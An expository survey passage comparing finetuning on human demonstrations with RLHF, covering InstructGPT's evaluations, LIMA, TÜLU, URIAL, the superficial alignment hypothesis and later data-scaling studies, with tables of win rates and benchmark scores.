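
| InstructGPT's opponent (all 175 billion parameters) | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on T0's data | 79% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt | 71% ± 4 |

On customers' prompts, people preferred InstructGPT to models finetuned on task collections by more than three to one. This reverses the benchmark comparison, in which Tk-Instruct, a model finetuned on a task collection, outscored InstructGPT.

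The task collections helped somewhat. On a scale from 1 to 7, labelers rated the FLAN and T0 versions above plain GPT-3 and about level with GPT-3 given a good set of solved examples. Two of the authors had found those examples through a contest in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3. An hour or two of work on the prompt thus helped these customers about as much as finetuning on nearly a million task examples.

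### Why the two gains don't add up

In principle, these win rates could show how much of InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN version came from better demonstrations and how much from preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each win rate $p$ corresponds to a gap in quality equal to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and gaps add. Labelers preferred the SFT model to the FLAN version 70.2% of the time, and InstructGPT to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, so the predicted gap between InstructGPT and the FLAN version is

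$$\log\frac{0.702}{0.298} + \log\frac{0.734}{0.266} \approx 0.857 + 1.015 = 1.872$$

For the FLAN version, the gap of 1.872 corresponds to a win rate of about 87%, but the observed rate was 78%. For the T0 version, the same calculation predicts 88%, and the observed rate was 79%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain these differences. Even if both win rates used in the FLAN calculation were at the low end of their margins, the prediction would be 84%, while the upper end of the observed rate's margin is 82%.

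One possible reason is that better demonstrations and preference training improved answers to the same prompts. If the FLAN version fails completely on 40% of prompts and matches the SFT model on the rest, it would have a 30% win rate against the SFT model. If InstructGPT's advantage over the SFT model is the same on every prompt, it should then beat the FLAN version 84% of the time. If InstructGPT instead always beats the SFT model on the prompts where the FLAN version fails, and only 56% of the time elsewhere, it should beat the FLAN version 73% of the time. The observed 78% is about halfway between.

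Noisy judgments would also shrink the observed gap. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so up to roughly 30% of their judgments could be random. If 30% were, the prediction for FLAN would fall from 87% to 81%.

The comparisons also may not fit on a single scale. Labelers rated the SFT model above GPT-3 prompted with solved examples, so InstructGPT should have beaten that version of GPT-3 more often than it beat the SFT model. It beat GPT-3 slightly less often, 71% of the time compared with 73.4%, though the margins of error overlap.

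InstructGPT's 78% win rate over the FLAN version corresponds to a gap of 1.27 in log-odds. The SFT model's lead over the FLAN version is about two-thirds of that gap, and InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model is about four-fifths. The two leads add up to more than the whole gap, so there is no single figure for how much demonstrations and preferences each contributed. Better demonstrations could account for anything from a fifth to two-thirds of the gap. Even a fifth is notable, since the SFT model was trained on about 13,000 prompts and the FLAN version on 70 times as many examples.

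### The prompt-mismatch explanation

Ouyang and colleagues think the models trained on task collections did poorly mainly because the tasks differed from what customers wanted. Researchers build benchmarks around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, and the rest included chat, rewriting and summarization. They add that public datasets lack variety in their inputs, at least of the kind that real users would type.

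The leveling off of the FLAN version's reward score supports this explanation, because it suggests that the model had learned all it usefully could from that data. But the shares of prompts are weaker evidence than they look. If the FLAN version matched the SFT model on classification and question answering and lost every other comparison, its overall win rate would be 9%. To reach the observed 30%, it would have to win about a quarter of the comparisons on the other prompts. The figures would fit equally well if it won 30% of the time on every kind of prompt, which would count against the explanation. Win rates for each category of prompt could distinguish these cases, but the published comparison pools them.

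A prompt can also fall in the same category as a benchmark task without resembling it. One of the paper's illustrative classification prompts calls for a rating of how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10, and an explanation. A model trained to output only a label would leave out the explanation. The style of the training answers could therefore matter as much as the subject of the prompts. Who wrote those answers could matter too, because the labelers who judged the models' outputs had also written the SFT model's demonstrations and may have preferred answers like their own. Later experiments that change only the demonstrations are better suited to separating these causes.

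The same explanation may apply to the gap between the SFT model and InstructGPT. Only 11% of the SFT model's training prompts came from customers, compared with 80% of the reward model's and all of those used in reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent benefit of preference data may therefore come from training on customers' prompts. An SFT model trained on demonstrations for 30,000 customer prompts might have closed part of the gap. Mixing kinds of demonstrations might have done so too. Ouyang and colleagues say that the broadest instruction-following model would combine task collections with customer-style data, but they did not report testing such a mixture.

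### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

The SFT model came much closer to InstructGPT on measures of harm, and outperformed it on some. Most of the figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. The rates of made-up information, which OpenAI published with its announcement of the models, combine all three model sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information when answering from a given text | 41% | 8% | 17% |
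| TruthfulQA: true answers | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity score, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Winogender: uncertainty about gender, in bits | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |

The first row covers tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the source. The SFT model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT, whose rate the paper gives as 21%. On this measure, demonstrations alone more than reproduced the effect of RLHF. Training on short answers may explain some of the difference, because a short summary has less room for invention.

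TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The SFT model gave true answers almost twice as often as GPT-3, but its rate of answers that were both true and informative was barely higher. It evidently learned to avoid false statements largely by saying little. Nearly all of InstructGPT's true answers were informative, but its rate of true and informative answers fell to 32% when it was also instructed to reply "I have no comment" if unsure.

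The TruthfulQA scores in the table come from an automatic grader, which exaggerated the gains from RLHF, as two of the test's creators pointed out to OpenAI. Human graders found statistically significant but small improvements over GPT-3, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. The original paper reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS version.

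To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings to complete and scored the completions with an automatic tool called Perspective. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for a respectful completion. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following the instruction. The SFT model had lower toxicity scores than GPT-3 whether the prompt asked for respectful language, offensive language or neither.

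Labelers who rated completions for a subset of these openings also found the SFT model the least toxic, but they judged its completions the least plausible continuations and ranked them last overall. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been producing very short or broken text. If so, its low toxicity is weak evidence that demonstrations can make a useful model less toxic.

The Winogender test compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic reporting that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. A model with no preference scores 1 bit. A score of 0.74 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between the sentences, and 0.50 to about 89 to 11. By this measure, finetuning on demonstrations made GPT-3 more biased, while InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3. But the measure doesn't distinguish stereotyped choices from unstereotyped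 ones, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that finetuning mostly made the models more certain. The pretraining text that the researchers mixed into InstructGPT's training seems to have returned its score to GPT-3's level, and preferences probably had little to do with it, since RLHF without that text scored 0.618.

None of these models reliably refused harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed other questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. Labelers had prioritized helpfulness when producing the training data, and only 0.9% of the SFT prompts and 6.9% of the reward model prompts involved sensitive content. The study therefore can't show how well either kind of training reduces harm when developers use it for that purpose.

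### The alignment tax

The researchers also tested their models on standard benchmarks and found that training a model to do what people want made it worse at other tasks, a loss they call an alignment tax. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with solved examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT model | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
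|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF in its basic form lowered all four scores. SFT lowered three of them, by less than RLHF on SQuADv2 and translation but by more on HellaSwag. To reduce the losses, the researchers alternated reinforcement-learning updates with next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data, using eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated. They call the resulting model InstructGPT. It recovered most of the lost performance, and labelers liked its answers about as much as those of the version trained without pretraining data.

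The KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, but increasing it did not fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model used GPT-3 itself as the reference model and raised the penalty's weight to 100 times its usual value, which also sharply reduced the reward.

Some of the tax remained, and it wasn't specific to RLHF. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2, so stopping at demonstrations would not have avoided the tax in this study. These figures are for models from 2022 and don't show how large the tax would be for newer models or methods.

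### Costs and the missing comparison

Training the SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Training InstructGPT took 60, but pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. The gain for users was large by comparison, since labelers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters.

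Labeler time matters more when choosing between demonstrations and preferences. The labelers ranked at least 130,000 answers to train the reward model. The researchers did not test how much the SFT model would have improved if the labelers had spent that time writing more demonstrations. The 73.4% win rate therefore doesn't establish that preferences are the better use of a labeler's time, because it compares a model trained on one set of demonstrations with a model trained on the same set plus a great deal of additional human work.

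The choice of judges and prompts also limits how far the results generalize. The judges had produced the training data, so the researchers repeated the main comparisons with labelers who had not. These labelers ranked the models similarly. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in it. However, the new labelers came from the same two companies, so the check doesn't cover people in general.

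People wrote the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations. Such prompts could have disadvantaged the original GPT-3, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Most of the customers had joined from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. A different group of users might have asked for more classification and less fiction, in which case the models trained on task collections would presumably have done better.

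### What OpenAI deployed

OpenAI made models called InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022, but these were not the RLHF models from the paper. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement says they used a "similar but slightly different training method". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that many people assumed the deployed models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with RLHF. It describes months of discussions with dozens of people in which text-davinci-002's odd behavior was treated as an effect of RLHF and nobody objected.

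OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained these models with SFT, on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This is close to rejection-sampling finetuning, with people instead of a program choosing the answers. Jan Leike said the model-written answers came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had gone through RLHF, the deployed models may have copied its effects. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the next version, text-davinci-003, as a true RLHF model.

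OpenAI therefore ran its main commercial service for most of 2022 on models trained by imitation. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, later argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF mattered little commercially because "Imitation learning works nearly as well". A commenter disagreed, pointing to ChatGPT's success and calling RLHF approximately its only difference from GPT-3. But ChatGPT's advantage over the original GPT-3 reflects training on both demonstrations and preferences, and OpenAI's customers had used a model finetuned by imitation between the two. The 73.4% win rate is compatible with Christiano's view because it measures how often people preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's, not how much better they found them.

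## Experiments that change only the demonstrations

The win rates that OpenAI reported in 2022 mix the effects of different prompts, answers and writers. Cleaner experiments became possible in 2023, after Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of strong base models. Several groups finetuned copies of the same model on different datasets with the same loss, so that only the examples changed.

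### One base model, twelve datasets

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, finetuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of 12 public datasets. They put every dataset into the same chat format and trained each model for two passes over its data. They tested the resulting models on benchmarks and on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 open-ended requests with those of OpenAI's RLHF model text-davinci-003.

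| Dataset | Source of the answers | Average answer length in training (tokens) | MMLU | Math word problems | Win rate against Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 42.3% | 14.5% | not tested |
| ShareGPT | Chatbots, in conversations that users shared | 358 | 49.3% | 27.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9% | 16.5% | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant | People, through crowdsourcing | 213 | 43.3% | 15.0% | 58.1% |
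| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0% | 9.5% | 21.9% |
| Baize | ChatGPT, talking to itself | 53 | 43.7% | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 68 | 42.5% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 91 | 45.6% | 18.0% | 13.7% |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 24 | 46.4% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| CoT | Existing datasets, with written-out reasoning | 53 | 44.2% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
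| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4% | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Existing datasets | 39 | 49.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Flan V2 | Existing datasets | 31 | 50.6% | 20.0% | 3.2% |

Flan V2, a sample of 100,000 examples from the Flan Collection, gave the largest gain on MMLU and the lowest win rate. CoT nearly tripled the score on math word problems but won only 6.0% of the open-ended comparisons. ShareGPT had the highest win rate, came within 1.3 points of Flan V2 on MMLU, and beat it on math, so a model can write answers that GPT-4 prefers without giving up benchmark scores.

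Ouyang and colleagues thought that task collections did poorly because their prompts differ from what customers ask. The prompts can't be the only cause, because Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca differ only in their answers to the same 52,002 prompts, and replacing Davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. GPT-4 was also the judge and may favor answers like its own, so the true difference could be smaller. Dolly also suggests that prompts aren't the only cause, since its requests were written from scratch instead of adapted from benchmarks, and it still won only 13.7% of comparisons.

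Open Assistant is the most relevant dataset for comparing demonstrations with RLHF because people wrote its answers. A model trained on it beat an RLHF model in 58.1% of comparisons. Models trained on ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca did better, but the answers in those datasets came largely or wholly from models that had already had preference training, so RLHF may explain part of their success.

The base model also matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained several base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of datasets. Their win rates against Davinci-003 were 23.5% for Pythia, 25.9% for OPT, 48.6% for LLaMA and 57.3% for LLaMA-2. Comparisons with Davinci-003 are therefore hard to interpret, because a win reflects the quality of LLaMA's pretraining as well as the quality of the demonstrations.

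Ouyang and colleagues had suggested mixing task collections with examples of the kind users ask for. One such mixture, of Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant, scored 50.2% on MMLU and 38.5% on math, far better than Open Assistant alone. But its win rate was 35.0%, compared with 58.1% for Open Assistant. Adding ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca raised the win rate to 56.5% and gave the best average over all the tests. Models trained on this larger mixture are called TÜLU.

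### Answer length and the GPT-4 judge

Flan V2's answers average 31 tokens and ShareGPT's average 358, and this difference in length may explain much of the difference in win rate. Models finetuned on the three datasets whose answers average more than 150 tokens won between 58% and 71% of comparisons. Answers in the other nine datasets average less than 100 tokens, and no model finetuned on one of these won more than 22%. The link is even closer for the finetuned models' own answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. They then wrote a dummy judge that always picks the answer with more distinct tokens, and its win rates explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

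This doesn't prove that GPT-4 rates answers higher just for being long. Listing five career ideas probably takes more than 31 tokens, and many people would prefer the longer answer too. Length also doesn't explain every result in the table. Dolly's answers are longer than Alpaca's, and Open Assistant's are longer than GPT4-Alpaca's, but in both cases the longer answers won less often. Still, a judge biased toward long answers would exaggerate the gap between task collections and other demonstrations.

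Eighteen researchers and students also compared models' answers to 332 requests. They rated the 65-billion-parameter TÜLU above a 7-billion-parameter version and above a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the mixture without chatbot answers, but below ChatGPT. Their ranking broadly matches GPT-4's, but they never saw a model trained on Flan V2 alone, so the 3.2% depends entirely on GPT-4's judgment. In an earlier comparison, OpenAI's labelers preferred a FLAN version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT 22% of the time. The models and requests were different, but people and GPT-4 agree that answers from task-collection models usually lose, though they may disagree on how often.

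The raters also marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it met the request without significant errors or repetition. Against Davinci-003, the small TÜLU had a win rate of 48.6%, compared with 43.4% for the large model trained without chatbot answers. But the raters marked the large model's answers acceptable more often. A model can therefore have a higher win rate despite failing more often, if its better answers are more impressive.

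### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few demonstrations a strong base model needs. They finetuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without preference training. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the answers to all sound like the same helpful assistant.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
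|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, lightly edited | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

LIMA took the top answer to highly rated questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, if that answer scored at least 10. It dropped answers that were short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. Readers' votes helped to choose the 400 Stack Exchange examples and the 150 stories, so LIMA relied on a great many human judgments about which answers were better.

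Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 new prompts, and could say that neither answer was significantly better.

| Rival | Rival's finetuning | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-003 | RLHF | 65% |
| Bard | not stated | 58% |
| Claude | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 46% |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 43% |

The fifth model compared with LIMA was the same LLaMA model finetuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. It lost to LIMA by more than Davinci-003 did. Because it shares a base model with LIMA, this comparison isolates the effect of the demonstrations and shows that 1,000 good examples can produce a better model than 52,000 worse ones. The other comparisons mix the effects of pretraining and finetuning. The percentages in LIMA's favor also include ties, and GPT-4's answer was strictly better than LIMA's 57% of the time.

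The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They found that 50% were excellent, another 38% met the prompt's requirements, and 12% failed. Most of these prompts resembled something in the training data, so the researchers also graded answers to 20 prompts that did not, such as a request for a stand-up routine. Of those answers, 45% were excellent and 20% failed.

LIMA's safety results were weaker. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user described a plan to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, it recommended a sedative and explained how to give it. Thirty prompts are too few to give a precise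 rate, but a developer could not deploy a model that helps with close to four in ten malicious requests.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different data and had ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. To test the effect of quality, they trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered examples scored half a point higher. To test the effect of diversity, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange data with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher, although the two sites differ in other ways too. To test the effect of quantity, they increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to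 sixteenfold, and the grades did not improve.

A few examples could still make a large difference if they were of a kind missing from the training data. LIMA was trained without any conversations, and in six of ten test chats it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Adding more examples of a familiar kind, by contrast, had not detectably raised the grades ChatGPT gave.

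### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, their word for finetuning a model to serve users, only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in the manner of an exam paper, a forum argument or a patient expert. On this view, finetuning selects the expert's manner, which the model already learned in pretraining. They infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough.

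If the hypothesis is right, demonstrations could well replace RLHF, because a model has little to learn from either method and a thousand examples can convey a style. But LIMA's results support the hypothesis less firmly than they seem to. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, and they concede that contact between the groups led to shared assumptions visible in the data. They chose the model checkpoint by hand, using 50 development prompts. They also say that LIMA is less robust than commercial models and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can produce a weak answer.

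Length is a problem here too. The averages in the table of sources imply that LIMA's training answers were about 685 tokens long, more than ten times as long as Alpaca's. If the crowdworkers liked fuller answers, LIMA would have won many comparisons for that reason alone. The finding that quantity doesn't matter comes from a small model trained on one source of data and graded by ChatGPT. If those grades mostly reflect style, they would level off once the style was right, even if the model were still getting better at something else.

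### Does more data teach more than style?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced the judge with tests that have right answers. They finetuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data, from 100 examples to as many as 10,000, for math, coding, following precise instructions and questions that require several steps. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, approximately as a power law:

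$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, each doubling would multiply the score by about 1.15, raising 20% to 23%. The law must break down before scores reach 100%, but the models' scores showed no sign of levelling off after 1,000 examples.

They then sorted the models' mistakes on the math problems and multi-step questions by type. Formatting mistakes nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Contrary to the hypothesis, reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew, and they accounted for most of the drop in total mistakes.

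Another of their experiments shows that a judge can miss this. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 math problems with worked solutions. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the math model's 0.24%, evidently favoring chatty explanations over correct arithmetic. But on the questions that require several steps, where the LIMA model was also less accurate, GPT-4o preferred the model trained for the task, by 57% to 20%.

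Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether finetuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3's pretraining and finetuned models on them. A base model finetuned this way correctly answered 37% of the questions that required combining an event with another fact. A model that had first been trained in multi-step reasoning on older material answered 55%. The earlier training made the model better at absorbing and using the news, though it did not supply the news itself.

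All the improvements came from SFT, so these results suggest that demonstrations can teach more than style and format, but that this takes many more than a thousand of them. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier work had suggested.

### Instruction following from a prompt

If finetuning mainly selects a style, a good prompt might select it too, without changing the model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much finetuning changes. They let a finetuned model write an answer and checked, at each token, what the base model would have chosen given the same text so far. The base Llama-2 model's first choice matched the RLHF version's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. The tokens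 that changed most related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Two models trained only with SFT differed from their base models on a similar share of tokens, and on many of the same ones.

This test can make the effect of finetuning look smaller than it is, because the base model predicts each token from the finetuned model's preceding text instead of its own. A single token can also determine the rest of an answer. For example, whether a model begins with "I cannot" or "Sure" largely determines whether it refuses or helps.

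Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing a general description of a helpful and honest assistant and three sample exchanges. In one exchange, the assistant refuses to suggest ways to torture a friend. They modeled the style of the answers on ChatGPT's, so URIAL may also reflect some influence of RLHF. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests.

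| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Finetuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The style of the samples mattered, since the smaller Llama-2 scored only 3.18 with ordinary, terse samples in the prompt. Answer length cannot explain all of URIAL's success, because on the largest model its answers averaged 171 words, compared with 258 for the RLHF version.

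Later tests were less favorable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, in which each request has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. With URIAL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 7.71 on first requests and 5.09 on follow-ups, compared with 8.96 and 8.51 for its finetuned version. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 and 5.04 with URIAL, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the finetuned GPT-4. URIAL did about as well as finetuning on first requests for only two models, both of which had been in the original study.

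Part of the weakness on follow-ups came from the demonstrations, which were all single exchanges. Extending them to two exchanges raised an 8-billion-parameter model's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, much as 30 conversations had helped LIMA. Zhao and colleagues also found that how a model chooses tokens matters more than researchers had noticed. When the 7-billion-parameter Mistral always took its most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 on first requests without any demonstrations, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Its finetuned version did about equally well under every setting. Finetuning seems to make the model give good answers reliably, even when it samples less likely tokens.

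They also compared prompting and finetuning on the same sets of examples, ranging in size from 3 to 4,000. With good data, the two methods scored almost the same on first requests, but finetuning was clearly better on follow-ups. The large gap between URIAL and commercial chat models therefore reflects how much more training those models had, including preference training in some cases, as well as the difference between a prompt and a change of weights.

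### Training on answers alone, or on one task

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed parts of the finetuning data to find out which parts a model needs. They call the result implicit instruction tuning, because models learned to follow instructions from training that wasn't designed to teach it. They compared these models with a base model finetuned in the usual way on LIMA's 1,030 examples. They used GPT-4-style automatic judging, with a correction for answer length that removes one of the main doubts about earlier win rates.

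Response tuning deletes every instruction from the finetuning data and trains the model on the answers alone. Training therefore raises only $p(y)$, the probability of an answer with no instruction before it. The model never learns from this data that a request for a tiramisu recipe calls for one. It still won 43.3% of comparisons with a model finetuned on both instructions and answers, while the base model without finetuning won 2.4%. Some answers repeat the question, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because removing most of the repetition made almost no difference.

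The base model must therefore already connect instructions with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues confirmed this by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's own answer than to the answer to a different instruction. The base Llama-2 did so 80.4% of the time and the finetuned version 77.4%. The base model still tends not to produce answers, because it assigns other continuations an even higher probability.

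Next they kept the instructions but trained on a single narrow task.

| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2 | Win rate, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes from their names | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |

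A model finetuned only to write poems still explained in prose how the US states got their names. The exception was the model finetuned on chess, which answered almost everything with a list of moves. OLMo is useful here because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation, that the model had already learned to follow instructions from data added for that purpose.

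Finally, without any training, they multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those of three hand-written rules. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repeated tokens, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular words throughout. This won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best narrow task. Leaving out any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

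Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates put the three rules about 70% of the way from the base model to the normally finetuned one, and response tuning about 93%. Most of the effect of a thousand demonstrations is therefore to make the model answer rather than continue text, which many kinds of training can do. The instructions and the careful choice of answers contribute the rest. But the comparison was with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA's data, not an RLHF model, so the experiment explains why demonstrations work so easily but leaves open whether they are enough to match RLHF. Because a model finetuned for one task may also answer every other kind of request, with no training in which ones to refuse, Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers test it as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

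### How much curated data is enough

Part of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis is about words, since no one had defined "capabilities" or said how much training would count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the amount of information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

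$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

which is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, a set of compressed training examples or a set of changes to the weights, so the definition puts prompting and finetuning on one scale. In these terms, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the model. No one can compute the exact minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit.

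The limits they found are low. Base models solved 3% to 30% of a set of math word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Even the largest programs did not improve much on that. Prompts worked best for very short programs, and small sets of training examples worked best for medium-length ones.

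This partly reconciles LIMA with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues. A little data can produce most of the improvement, but the rest takes far more, so how much is enough depends on the target score. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, math scores kept rising until about 6 gigabytes, but in models that had already been through their developers' full finetuning, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that this finetuning had included training data for the same math and instruction-following tests, which could explain part of the effect. All their tasks were also scored automatically, and the instruction-following task covered only requirements that a program can check. A few kilobytes might be enough for these tasks but not for giving advice that people prefer or refusing the right requests.

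*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares the amount of training data with the results for 1,449 training methods that AI systems devised to reduce problems such as hallucination, social bias and privacy violations. Methods for hallucination used about ten times as many examples as methods for social bias. Within a given problem, methods with more data generally did no better, and for social bias and privacy violations the best tenth used less data than the worst. But the methods also differed in their training objectives, filtering and settings, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding good examples to one method and changing nothing else.

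## Experiments that compare demonstrations with preference data

Better demonstrations can improve a model a great deal, but preference data might improve it further. To test this, several groups finetuned copies of the same base model on demonstrations, on preference data, or on both. Most of these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and had another language model judge the results.

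### Splitting an annotation budget

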